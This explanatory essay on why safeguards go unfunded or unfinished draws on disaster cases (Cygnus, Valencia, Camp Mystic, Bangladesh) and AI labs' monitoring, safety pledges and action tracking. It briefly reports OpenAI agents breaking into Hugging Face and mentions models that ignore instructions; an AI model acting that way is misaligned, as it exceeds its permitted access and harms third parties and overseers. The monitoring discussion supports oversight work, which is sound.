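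In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) say they think this research has misled people about voters. In their large national surveys, most Americans preferred spending on prevention to spending on relief, even when it meant higher taxes. They also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. They think voters fail to reward prevention because they rarely hear about it, and that legislators add to the problem by assuming the public does not care.

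Survey answers don't commit anyone to anything, so I would not put much weight on them alone, but the ballot measures are real votes. Texans approved the flood fund in 2019. But about a week after the 2025 flood, some Kerr residents protested when commissioners discussed a tax increase to pay for the recovery, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers largely ignored recommendations aimed at helping rural areas* (2025).

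The two studies can both be right, because Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted, while Gilens and colleagues mostly measured what people wanted. If voters want prevention but don't notice it, an official who buys a warning system should test it often, and loudly enough for voters to notice.

### Forgetting, and the empty mask stockpile

Officials make the same mistakes as voters. In *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther of the Wharton business school attribute these mistakes to six biases. People think too little about the distant future (*myopia*) and forget past disasters too quickly (*amnesia*). They expect to escape harm themselves (*optimism*). When unsure, they leave things as they are (*inertia*). They look at only a few of the relevant facts (*simplification*), and they copy what others do (*herding*).

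Amnesia fits Kerr County well. The river authority raised its tax by 46% after the deaths in 1987, and a generation later it was cutting taxes with money that could have replaced the system. Herding fits less well, because commissioners took up the project in 2016 partly because they saw that neighbouring counties had better warnings. Six biases can explain almost any failure afterwards, so the list is more useful for designing a remedy. For example, officials can counter myopia by describing a 1% yearly risk as a 22% risk over 25 years (1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.22), which people take more seriously even though the risk is the same.

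The US government's emergency stock of masks shows that protection has to be bought again after it is used. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the Strategic National Stockpile gave out about 85 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that protect health workers, and never replaced most of them. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the stockpile held about 12 million, while the health department thought the country might need 3.5 billion in a severe pandemic.

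The stockpile's managers made this choice because their budget was tight and they gave priority to medicines that no ordinary customer buys, such as those for smallpox and anthrax. Hospitals could get masks from commercial suppliers, but those suppliers cannot meet demand when hospitals worldwide want masks at the same time. With a rule requiring automatic refills after each use, the managers would not have had to compete for the money again once the emergency was over.

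### What safeguards cost an AI developer

A lab faces a higher cost than Kerr County did, and the cost grows with the lab's work. OpenAI's internal monitoring, for example, takes an extra 20% of computing power. The monitors are classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every *token*, a small unit of text. OpenAI wants them to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Constantin reports that the company now requires them in all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

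If the lab can't get more chips, this monitoring extends a 100-day training run to 120 days, or the lab can do about 17% less work in 100 days (1 − 1/1.2). Either way, the loss affects the research team immediately.

The lab pays this cost, but much of the benefit goes to outsiders, just as it would have gone to the campers in Kerr County. If monitoring stops an agent from breaking into another company, that company may never know it was in danger. The lab itself benefits by avoiding lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

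These costs can fall quickly. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its classifiers for blocking dangerous requests added 23.7% to the computing cost of running its model. A year later it reported that a new version added about 1%. A lab that funds research early may therefore have a much cheaper safeguard by the time it needs one. If it waits until the week of a release, it has to use an existing safeguard at its current cost.

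### The 20% pledge

OpenAI once promised to fund this kind of research in advance. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. The sources were unnamed and some may have left unhappy, but their account agrees with Leike's.

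The promise also applied only to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and labs' computing power has grown very fast since then. If a company's total triples every year, 20% of the original amount is only about 2% of the total after two years. The promise did not specify whether the team would get its share evenly over time or mostly at the end, so managers could say at any point that the rest was still to come.

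In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company". The new version drops the old date, which makes the promise larger, but it also covers much more than alignment research. Where monitoring adds 20% to the computing that a task uses, it makes up a sixth of the total, or about 17%. If OpenAI counts monitoring as a safety effort, it could nearly meet the new commitment on that work without doing any alignment research. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would let outsiders check either version.

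### Ways to secure the money early

The cases suggest three ways for a lab to pay for safeguards before it urgently needs them.

| Method | Main advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of the budget or computing power | Grows with the company | Managers redefine the total or what counts as safety |
| Ring-fenced fund, which managers can't spend on anything else | Survives a bad year | Strict terms leave it unspent, or nobody refills it |
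| Condition on training or release | The team that wants to proceed has to find the money | Leaders waive it under pressure |

A condition works best for a safeguard that already exists. OpenAI's rule on monitoring, for example, requires a team that wants to train a powerful model to include the monitors in its plan. The product team then has to justify going without them, whereas otherwise the safety team would have to ask for computing power and the product team could refuse. A lab could strengthen the rule by setting aside the money and not starting the run until someone outside the product team had confirmed the reserve.

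Conditions do much less for research, because a lab can't be required to use a safeguard that hasn't been invented. A fund or a fixed share suits research better. The Superalignment team seems to have had a promised share but no control over it, and had to keep asking. A lab could instead give the head of safety research direct control over a set number of chips and publish how many the team used each quarter. If the share is a percentage, the lab should apply it to current computing power and list what counts.

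Whichever method a lab chooses, the money has to cover running costs as well as construction. Click2Houston's *Dozens of Texas counties working on plans to install flood warning sirens* (2026) reports that one local official said her county probably can't afford the yearly upkeep of its new sirens. A state senator replied that nobody can estimate those costs until all the systems are in place. For a lab's monitors, the equivalent cost is paying staff to read the alerts, including at night and after the first few months without an incident.

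## Seeing that agreed actions get finished

Once a safeguard is funded, someone still has to build it while more urgent work keeps arriving. An *open action* is a measure that an organisation has agreed or been advised to take but that has not been completed. Britain drew up a long list of these after a pandemic exercise in 2016, and most were still open in June 2020, months into the Covid-19 pandemic.

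### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus lasted three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from the health service, 13 government departments, the devolved nations, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons. They imagined the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The main events were four mock meetings of COBR, where the UK government manages national emergencies.

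The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand enough. Organisations had planned separately, and people relied on memories of the mild 2009 pandemic instead of consulting the plans. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would need a lot of support to take them. The exercise report concluded that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

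Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, traced what happened next.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | A cabinet sub-committee on emergencies discusses pandemic influenza, but nobody mentions the main finding of Cygnus. The sub-committee never meets again |
| March 2017 | The government sets up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the follow-up work |
| April 2017 | The board draws up a work plan, with everything due by early 2018 |
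| August 2017 | A senior official warns that the Department of Health has not committed enough resources |
| April 2018 | Two ministers report progress and set out another 12 months of work |
| November 2018 to November 2019 | The board does not meet |
| June 2020 | 14 of the 22 lessons are still incomplete |

Officials had completed eight lessons in 44 months, or one every five and a half months. At that pace, they would have finished the other 14 in November 2026.

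Finishing all 22 would probably not have given Britain mass testing or a plan for lockdown. Cygnus considered only influenza, and the board's work plan left out three ideas that ministers had agreed in February 2017 to pursue: asking non-essential workers to stay at home, planning for several kinds of pandemic, and considering more radical ways to slow transmission. But some of the work would have been useful against any virus. The board finished a draft emergency bill, which officials drew on when they needed a law in March 2020, but it did not finish the plans for expanding health and social care.

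Scotland got further, with only 8 of the 22 lessons incomplete when Covid-19 arrived. The two governments may have judged completion differently, but Scottish officials had also lost months to other priorities and still got further, so faster progress seems to have been possible. Wales appears to have put off its own work until the UK board updated the 2011 influenza strategy, which the board never did.

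An earlier exercise had dealt with a virus much closer to the one that causes COVID-19. In February 2016, the participants in Exercise Alice imagined an outbreak of the MERS coronavirus and agreed 12 actions. One was to write a briefing on South Korea's MERS outbreak, in which the authorities had quarantined about 17,000 people. Another was to write a plan comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The Department of Health was supposed to assign the actions to people but did not. Its top civil servant told the Inquiry that staff had partly pursued some of them. Staff completed neither the briefing nor the plan.

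### Why the work stalled

Many witnesses blamed Brexit. From late 2018, officials moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for a no-deal Brexit. By January 2019 the Cabinet Office unit for civil emergencies had paused everything except that work and a few essential activities.

Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had made Britain "match fit" for Covid-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy, built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more about its supply chains. These preparations helped, but they did not replace a plan for care homes.

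Hallett concluded that the board would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer, and the dates support this. The official warned about resources more than a year before the board stopped meeting, and the work had already missed its first deadline by April 2018, so Brexit planning lengthened an existing delay.

Moving staff to a more urgent danger can still be the right decision. Suppose finishing the social care plan would prevent £5 billion of harm in a severe pandemic, and the chance of one is 2% a year. Delaying the plan by a year then costs £100 million on average (0.02 × £5 billion). If preparing for a no-deal Brexit is worth more than that, officials should pause the pandemic work. They should also record the pause's expected cost, who accepted it, and when the work will restart. Instead, the chair reminded the board in November 2018 that giving priority to some areas should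 not mean giving less to others, although with a fixed number of staff it has to.

It was also unclear who had to restart the work. Two departments chaired the board jointly, and it reported through two ministers to the sub-committee that had stopped meeting and that Hallett describes as "effectively abolished". Matt Hancock told the Inquiry that, as health secretary, he had been reassured that there was "a resourced structure to make it happen", but the board did not meet for a year of his time in office.

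Hallett also criticises the use of jargon and euphemism to disguise unfinished tasks. The ministers' letter of April 2018 seems a fair example. They wrote that a lot had been achieved but there was "more to do to both maintain and enhance preparedness to an acceptable level". A busy reader could miss that preparedness was not yet acceptable.

Her other main complaint is that officials produced long plans and guidance documents instead of the infrastructure to deal with an outbreak. They also kept rediscovering the same problems. Contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and the need for a care homes strategy had already come up in an exercise in 2003, during the SARS epidemic. Staff turnover and secrecy made this worse. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only through another body's legal action in 2020 and first heard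 of Exercise Alice in 2022.

Follow-up to the Hurricane Pam exercise in Louisiana had failed in a similar way. The exercises showed that evacuation transport in New Orleans and social care in Britain would not cope, and each government put off the follow-up when money or staff ran short. The Louisiana planners were more candid, saying their transport planning was less than 10% done after a year. Britain had more than three years, but the extra time did not help much without someone checking what was finished.

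### Tracking a recommendation until it closes

The US National Transportation Safety Board does this kind of checking routinely. It investigates transport accidents and recommends changes for regulators, companies and other bodies to make, but it can't order them to. It sends each recommendation to a named recipient and publishes the recommendation's status until it is closed. The recipient reports what it has done, and the Safety Board decides whether that is good enough. The US Department of Transportation must by law reply within 90 days to any recommendation it receives, with either a timetable or its reasons for refusing.

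These are the most important of the board's status codes:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open – Await Response | The recipient has not yet replied |
| Open – Acceptable Response | The recipient has a suitable plan but has not finished |
| Open – Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is moving too slowly, and the board is still pressing |
| Closed – Acceptable Action | The recipient did what the board asked |
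| Closed – Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient achieved the same aim in another way |
| Closed – Unacceptable Action | The recipient did not do it, and the board has stopped pressing |
| Closed – No Longer Applicable | Events have made the recommendation irrelevant |

The codes show whether an action has only been promised, has been refused or has been completed. Under such a system, Cygnus's social care lesson would probably have been marked "Open – Unacceptable Response" throughout 2019, which is harder to misread than "more to do".

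The Safety Board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and puts its acceptance rate at a little over 80%. Any such rate depends on whether it counts open cases. If recipients act acceptably on 60 of 100 recommendations, refuse 15 and are still working on 25, the rate is 80% of closed cases but 60% of the total. An investigator can also raise the rate by recommending easier changes. Still, many of the board's recommendations are narrow and technical, so it can usually tell whether the recipient has done what it asked.

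Tracking a recommendation does not compel anyone to act on it. Around 1970, the board first called for automatic systems that stop trains before they collide. It maintained the recommendation for half a century, but the work got done only because Congress required it in 2008, after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people. Railways finished installing the systems in December 2020.

### Britain's second list

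British inquiries have had less success. Around 30 inquiries into healthcare scandals made more than 1,400 recommendations over three decades, and public bodies fully implemented only about one in five, according to Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Why we’ve launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*. This figure isn't directly comparable to the Safety Board's 80%, because inquiries often recommend broad reforms. But an inquiry also usually closes once it has reported, so it can't check on progress.

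The UK Covid-19 Inquiry tried to avoid this by setting deadlines. Its first ten recommendations, listed in *Inquiry Recommendations*, include creating a single cabinet-level committee for major emergencies within a year, holding a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and reporting regularly to Parliament. The government should publish its findings within three months of each exercise and, within six months, an action plan that names who will do what.

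By late September 2026, the government had responded to the Inquiry's first three reports. The bereaved families' group rated its progress on 36 recommendations:

| Rating | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On track | 11 | 31% |
| Moderate progress | 13 | 36% |
| Little progress | 6 | 17% |
| Rejected | 6 | 17% |

The group campaigned for the Inquiry and wants to put pressure on ministers, so it may rate progress strictly. None of its four ratings means "finished", so a recommendation that is on track may still be open. The government also assesses its own progress on a public dashboard. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) first linked to the dashboard in November 2025, and officials redesigned the dashboard a year later.

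The six rejections are not necessarily a bad sign. A government may have good reasons to reject a recommendation, and if it does so openly, people can argue with those reasons. Officials left the actions from Exercise Alice unassigned instead of openly rejecting them, so nobody could challenge their reasons.

Between September and November 2025, the government also ran Exercise Pegasus, which it described as the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. This meets the recommendation to hold one. Under the Inquiry's timetable, the findings would have been due by about February 2026 and the action plan by about May. Britain was already good at holding exercises, so the more important test will be how many of the plan's actions are still open when the next exercise is held, by late 2028.

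### The White House commitments

Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also agreed to a list of eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises, which included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

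In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked for themselves whether companies had kept the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

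The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three indicators, and nobody met all three. The paper gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure fits the breakdown, which leaves Amazon and Google with one indicator each:

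(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (16 × 3) = 8/48 ≈ 17%

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and companies have good reasons to keep some security details private. Some of the companies that scored zero on model weight security develop few models of their own.

The high scores need similar care. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and audio, but many passed because they made no models that generate either. The Safety Board would call that "No Longer Applicable" and not count it as a success. The scores also can't show that signing changed anything. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but the first group may already have been doing more of what the White House asked.

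The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements, largely because the commitments were vague and companies published different amounts of detail. Wang and colleagues decided that a company met the commitment to empower "trust and safety teams" if it identified such a team and gave it adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. The companies and the White House could have agreed on a test like this at the outset.

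### A disputed reorganisation at OpenAI

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as it merged safety and research under a new vice-president.

The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of the month, weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin's account of the report, senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Constantin worried that no single team now had the whole picture.

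OpenAI replied on 18 August that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team". It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Constantin added OpenAI's reply to the article and admitted she should have asked for comment before publishing.

The two accounts largely match on who does the work but differ on whether those people still form a team. That matters less than whether someone is responsible for each of the old team's duties. Someone was evidently responsible for the main tests, since OpenAI's staff finished assessing Astra about a month later.

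Work that belongs to no single subject is easier to overlook, such as looking for new kinds of risk or deciding what to do about a model that is good at hacking and also tends to ignore instructions. Jain may well have taken on these duties. No public evidence shows that OpenAI dropped any of them, but outsiders have no list of the team's open actions to check, and such a list would settle much of the dispute.

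### A sample register

A register can have a column for each of the five questions to ask of a plan, which cover its measure, capacity, owner, date and evidence. This example, dated 1 June, uses invented details for an imaginary lab that signed the White House commitment to protect unreleased weights.

| Action | Resources | Owner | Due | Status | Evidence needed to close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
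| Cut the number of staff who can copy weights from 200 to 20 | 2 engineers | Head of infrastructure | 1 March | Closed, acceptable | Outside auditor counts the accounts with access |
| Detect unusual copying by staff | 4 of 6 analysts hired | Head of security | 1 April, now 1 August | Open, late | Testers try to copy a dummy file 30 times, and analysts catch at least 27 |
| Require two people to approve any export of weights | 1 engineer | None since 12 May | 1 July | Open, no owner | Testers fail to export a dummy file with one approval |
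| Pause exports while the alarm system is down | None | Chief executive | 1 May | Closed, refused | Signed reasons, sent to the board |

The lab keeps the original date when it sets a new one. Otherwise the second action would look on time, just as the Cygnus work might have looked in April 2018 to someone who saw only the new timetable.

The third action lost its owner when someone left or changed jobs. A lab can prevent this by delaying any reorganisation until every open action has a new owner. Following this rule in July would have taken OpenAI very little effort, and the company could have answered the *Financial Times* by publishing the list of actions and their owners, with sensitive entries removed.

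Refusing the fourth action may be a mistake, but the chief executive had to sign the decision, so the board can challenge it. The lab should treat a pause the same way. If someone moves the analysts to a product launch for three months, that person should sign for the delay and set a date for their return.

Someone other than its owner should decide when an action is closed, using evidence from a test wherever possible. The test also has to include enough attempts. If the analysts catch only 70% of attempts on average, they have about a 15% chance of catching at least nine out of ten, but only about a 1% chance of catching at least 27 out of 30.

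Managers who see only a closure rate will be tempted to finish the easy actions first. This lab has closed half of its list, counting one action it refused, but an employee with access could still export the weights acting alone, possibly unnoticed. The lab should mark in advance the actions that are essential to meeting its commitment and report on those separately. Anthropic could organize its public roadmap of safety goals in much the same way.

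## Acting on a flood warning in time

An organisation can finish every action on its register and still fail in an emergency, because somebody has to use the equipment in time. Floods are good cases for studying this step because weather services and river authorities record when they send each message, and investigators can compare those times with the arrival of the water.

A flood warning passes through six links:

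1. Gauges, radar or people on the spot detect heavy rain or rising water.
2. Forecasters estimate where the water will go, and when.
3. The weather service or river authority issues an official warning.
4. A local official decides what to do about it, such as closing roads or evacuating a street.
5. Someone alerts the public.
6. People move.

The first three links can be fast, because forecasters work around the clock and follow a routine. The local decision often takes longer, because officials may be asleep, in a meeting or unsure who is in charge. People also rarely move at the first alert. They first look outside, ring relatives and watch what the neighbours do. Disaster researchers call this *milling*.

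Suppose forecasters can see a flood three hours before it reaches a town. They take 15 minutes to issue a warning. Officials take 45 minutes to reach one another, 60 to agree and 15 to write an alert. Residents then spend 20 minutes checking the alert and 20 walking uphill. These steps take 175 minutes, leaving five to spare. If the officer on duty could send the alert without consulting anyone, residents would gain 105 minutes. Forecasters would need to see the flood four hours and 45 minutes ahead to give residents the same extra time.

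### Valencia, 29 October 2024

About 230 people died in the Spanish province of Valencia when a slow-moving storm system, called a *dana* in Spanish, flooded the towns around the regional capital. The national government runs the weather service (AEMET) and the river authority, while the regional government runs civil protection and decides whether to send an alert to people's phones.

The forecast was early but not exact. According to AEMET's *Informe sobre el episodio meteorológico de precipitaciones torrenciales y persistentes* (2024), forecasters first mentioned a possible dana on 20 October. On 27 October they expected parts of the region to get more than 150 mm of rain in a day. The University of Valencia cancelled its classes the evening before the flood.

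Most of the times below come from the AEMET report and a log by Spain's environment ministry (MITECO, 2024). The ministry oversees both national agencies, so it has a stake in the argument about blame. The Poyo is a usually dry ravine that runs through several of the towns where people died.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:36 | AEMET issues a red warning, its highest level, for the province's southern coast |
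| 09:41 | AEMET extends the red warning to the northern coast and northern interior |
| 12:07 | The river authority emails regional civil protection that the Poyo was carrying 264 cubic metres of water a second at 11:40 |
| 16:13 | It reports that the Poyo has fallen to 28.7 |
| 17:00 | The regional emergency committee meets |
| 18:05 | The river authority warns that the Forata dam, on another river, could break |
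| 18:43 | It reports the Poyo at 1,686 and rising |
| 20:11 | The regional government sends its first phone alert |

The alert came more than 12 hours after the first red warning, when water was already running through many of the towns.

The regional president, Carlos Mazón, and his ministers blamed the national agencies. The river authority emailed no flow reading for the Poyo between 16:13 and 18:43, while the flow grew almost sixtyfold, and in its last message before the gap it had said the water was falling. AEMET had also underestimated the rain. It mentioned 180 mm in 12 hours in its red warnings, but the gauge at Turís recorded 720 mm.

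Both complaints are accurate, and anyone watching only the river readings would have been badly misled that afternoon. But the ministry's log also lists seven automatic emails sent during the gap, reporting heavy rain in the Poyo's catchment or at Chiva, upstream of the worst-hit towns. The gap also can't explain the 88 minutes between the 18:43 email and the phone alert.

Some of the lost time had more mundane causes. Late that morning, AEMET's forecasters and regional civil protection needed seven calls over 35 minutes to complete one conversation, because lines failed or someone had to hang up. Salomé Pradas, the regional interior minister, said in a television interview soon after the flood that a technician had told her about the phone-alert system at around eight that evening. She later said she had known that it existed. In either case, she seems not to have practised using it.

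The wording of the first alert also mattered, because it told people to avoid travelling but didn't tell those on ground floors to go upstairs. *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"* (Marco, 2026) reports that the investigating judge has since criticised the official advice to stay indoors as wrong for people on ground floors and in garages.

The judge is investigating Pradas and Emilio Argüeso, who was the region's senior emergencies official. In October 2026 she saw "clear indications" that deaths in La Torre, a district on the southern edge of Valencia city, were avoidable, according to Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026). El Plural's *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* (2026) adds that she linked these deaths to the two officials' failure to carry out their duties.

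Mazón resigned as president after the first anniversary of the flood but kept his seat in the regional parliament, so only a higher court can investigate him. *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat* (Marco, 2026) says he is taking part in the case as a kind of "potential suspect". In November the judge refused to open speculative investigations of the towns' mayors, reasoning that they had no legal duty to protect the public in this emergency. *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida* (Marco, 2026) reports that she was also looking into a failed meeting that the regional government had called to warn about the Forata dam. She has extended the inquiry to April 2027, partly to wait for deleted messages from Mazón's chief of staff (Barrionuevo, 2026, *La jueza alarga hasta abril de 2027 la causa de la DANA*). Her findings are therefore provisional, and no court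 has yet tried anyone.

### Texas, 4 July 2025

Kerr County had failed for years to fund a flood warning system, but National Weather Service alerts still reached people's phones there. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) gives the timeline. The service issued a flood watch, meaning that flooding was possible, at 1:18 p.m. on 3 July. At 1:14 a.m. the next day, it issued a flash flood warning that set off phones in the area, 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage at the village of Hunt.

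People in Kerrville, about ten miles downstream, got much less notice, although forecasters saw the flood coming in time. The service issued a river flood warning for the city at 3:33 a.m., almost two and a half hours before the water reached flood stage there. Most of the people who needed the warning didn't get it, because the alert system was set not to send that type to phones. The first phone alert to cover Kerrville came at 5:34 a.m., 26 minutes before flood stage.

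The forecasters also began trying to call the county at about 3:38 a.m. They reached the sheriff's office at 4:32 and the emergency coordinator at 6:19. The coordinator was home sick, and the county judge, who heads the county's government, was away at a lake house. The county's emergency plan required "High Readiness" after a flash flood warning and named a stand-in for the coordinator, but nobody had taken over the watch. The plan's list of suitable actions, such as evacuating low ground, began with "may include", so even an official on watch could have followed the plan without moving anyone.

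The warning at 1:14 a.m. described the flooding as life-threatening and named Hunt, though the county judge said afterwards that "no one knew this kind of flood was coming" (OPB, 2025). He has a point about the flood's size, since the flood watch mentioned up to seven inches of rain in isolated places and ten to fifteen fell.

#### Camp Mystic

Of the 119 people who died or are still missing in Kerr County, 28 were at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the river above Hunt. They were 25 campers, two counsellors and the director, Dick Eastland. The *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026), by the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees, draws on more than 150 interviews and on data from phones and watches.

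The camp had a one-page written emergency plan posted in every building. In a flood, campers had to stay in their cabins and wait for instructions. The stated reason was that "all cabins are constructed on high, safe locations." State rules required a procedure for evacuating each building, but the plan had one only for fires, not for floods. A state inspector still marked the camp as complying on 2 July, two days before the flood. The inspectors were sanitation specialists who checked that a plan existed, that it was posted and that staff had trained on it. The state did not approve the plan's substance, although people have since called it an approved plan.

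| Time | Warnings and river | At the camp |
|---|---|---|
| 1:14 a.m. | Flash flood warning | Eastland and a night watchman are awake, and several counsellors' phones receive the alert |
| 1:45 | | Eastland wakes his son to help move boats and equipment |
| 2:30 | | Counsellors from the two cabins nearest the river run to the office to report water indoors. Eastland and his son take it for run-off from the hill and tell them to use towels |
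| About 3:00 | River reaches flood stage at Hunt | Eastland begins evacuating, a few cabins at a time, by car |
| 3:23 | | A photograph shows campers still able to walk to higher ground |
| 3:51 | | Eastland is under more than 20 feet of water. He had apparently loaded one whole cabin into his car |
| 4:03 | Flash flood emergency, the gravest alert | Water is sweeping girls out of two more cabins |
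| 5:10 | River peaks at 37.5 feet at Hunt | |

For about two hours after the warning, every girl could have walked the short distance to safety. Staff played a bugle call over the camp's loudspeakers every night, but nobody used them to order an evacuation. At least 39 adults, not counting the cabin counsellors, were on the same side of the flooded creek as the cabins, but none of them had a task in a flood. The counsellors had no radios or phones in their cabins. Some saved their campers by disobeying the plan and pushing the girls through windows towards the hill.

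The Eastland family told lawmakers that they had been unprepared and had moved the girls too late (The Texas Tribune, 2026). One of the sons added that nobody had questioned the plan before, and that sending girls out in lightning was dangerous too. The lightning was a real risk, but a short walk at 1:30 a.m. would have been much less dangerous than the river. In an earlier flood, in 1932, the camp's director saw the water nearing the dining hall at lunchtime and sent the campers out the back door and up a hill.

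*Texas lawmakers issue final Camp Mystic investigative report* (Nogueras Ramos, 2026) quotes investigator Michael Massengale, who said the camp's arrangements "may as well have been no plan at all". The written plan may have been worse than no plan, because it gave teenagers a reason to wait. It also makes the usual explanation, that warnings didn't reach people, look incomplete. In *Kerr County lacked 'last mile' warning to get NWS alerts to residents* (Washington Examiner, 2025), which noted that the county had no sirens, a weather service union official called the disaster a failure of the "last mile of communication". Sirens would have woken people along the river, including the girls at Camp Mystic, but the girls' instructions were to stay where they were.

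Lawmakers say they have since passed laws to fix every deficiency in the report except one, the counsellors' inability to contact the owners. The state police are also pursuing a criminal investigation. They said in a court document that they believe camp leaders committed crimes including manslaughter (DeGuzman, 2026, *Texas Rangers pursuing Camp Mystic criminal investigation*). That is an allegation, and the report's writers say they did not set out to settle anyone's legal responsibility.

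Staff at Mo-Ranch, another camp in the county, acted without waiting for officials. The Associated Press reported in July 2025 that a facilities manager saw the river rising at about 1 a.m. and told his boss, and that they moved about 70 people out of a building near the water. Everyone there survived. Mo-Ranch is on a different fork of the river, so its staff may have faced an easier problem.

### The Ahr valley, July 2021

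About 135 people died when the river Ahr flooded in western Germany on the night of 14 July 2021. The European flood-forecasting service had begun sending notices about the Rhine basin days earlier. That afternoon the state's forecasters predicted that the river would reach more than five metres at Altenahr, where the record was 3.71 metres. The district authority did not call for an evacuation until after 11 p.m., and then only for buildings within 50 metres of the river. In Sinzig, near the mouth of the Ahr, 12 residents of a home for disabled people drowned in the early hours, long after the flood had wrecked villages upstream.

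In the early evening, the forecasters cut their prediction to about four metres before raising it again to almost seven. The cut may have reassured officials at a critical moment, but even the lowest figure would have broken the record. Prosecutors later dropped their case against the head of the district because they could not establish that an earlier evacuation order would have saved lives. As with Fukushima, it is easier to show that an official acted slowly than to prove what acting sooner would have achieved.

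### Bangladesh's cyclone programme

A cyclone in November 1970 killed an estimated 300,000 to 500,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Forecasters had seen the storm, but many people on the coast received no useful warning and had nowhere safe to go. The Red Cross and the new country's government then set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, which trains volunteers in coastal villages.

When the weather office raises its numbered danger signal, the programme passes the number to village teams by radio and phone. Volunteers put up flags, adding one for each stage of danger, and go from house to house with megaphones. At the highest signals they take people to shelters, which are mostly concrete buildings on pillars that serve as schools the rest of the year. The teams rehearse this regularly, and standing orders list what each official has to do at each signal.

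| Cyclone | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|
| 1970 (Bhola) | 300,000–500,000 |
| 1991 | 139,000 |
| 2007 (Sidr) | 3,400–4,200 |

All three storms had winds of well over 200 km/h, and the coastal population grew between storms. *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* (Haque et al., 2012) credits the fall in deaths mainly to better warnings, shelters and evacuation.

The comparison somewhat overstates the programme's effect. Sidr came ashore near low tide, and partly over the Sundarbans, a mangrove forest with few inhabitants that weakened the wave. The 1991 cyclone struck a crowded coast at night, near high tide. The country also built embankments and grew richer. These differences could explain much of the drop in deaths from 1991 to 2007, but probably not all of it, since deaths fell by a factor of more than 30. Comparisons with 1970 are less precise, because nobody knows that year's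 death toll to within 100,000.

The 1991 figure is evidence against crediting the volunteers alone, because their programme was almost 20 years old by then. The country had too few shelters for the people it warned. *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991* (Bern et al., 1993) surveyed the fates of 1,123 people in 45 groups of houses. About 22% of those who did not reach a brick or concrete building died, and everyone who reached one survived. The sample was not random, and the people who reached shelter may have lived closer or left earlier, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to these limitations alone.

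### Deciding before the night

Cyclones are easier to prepare for than flash floods because forecasters can follow them for days. Bangladesh's volunteers have time to walk round a village warning people, while Camp Mystic had about two hours. When notice is shorter, someone has to make more of the decisions beforehand.

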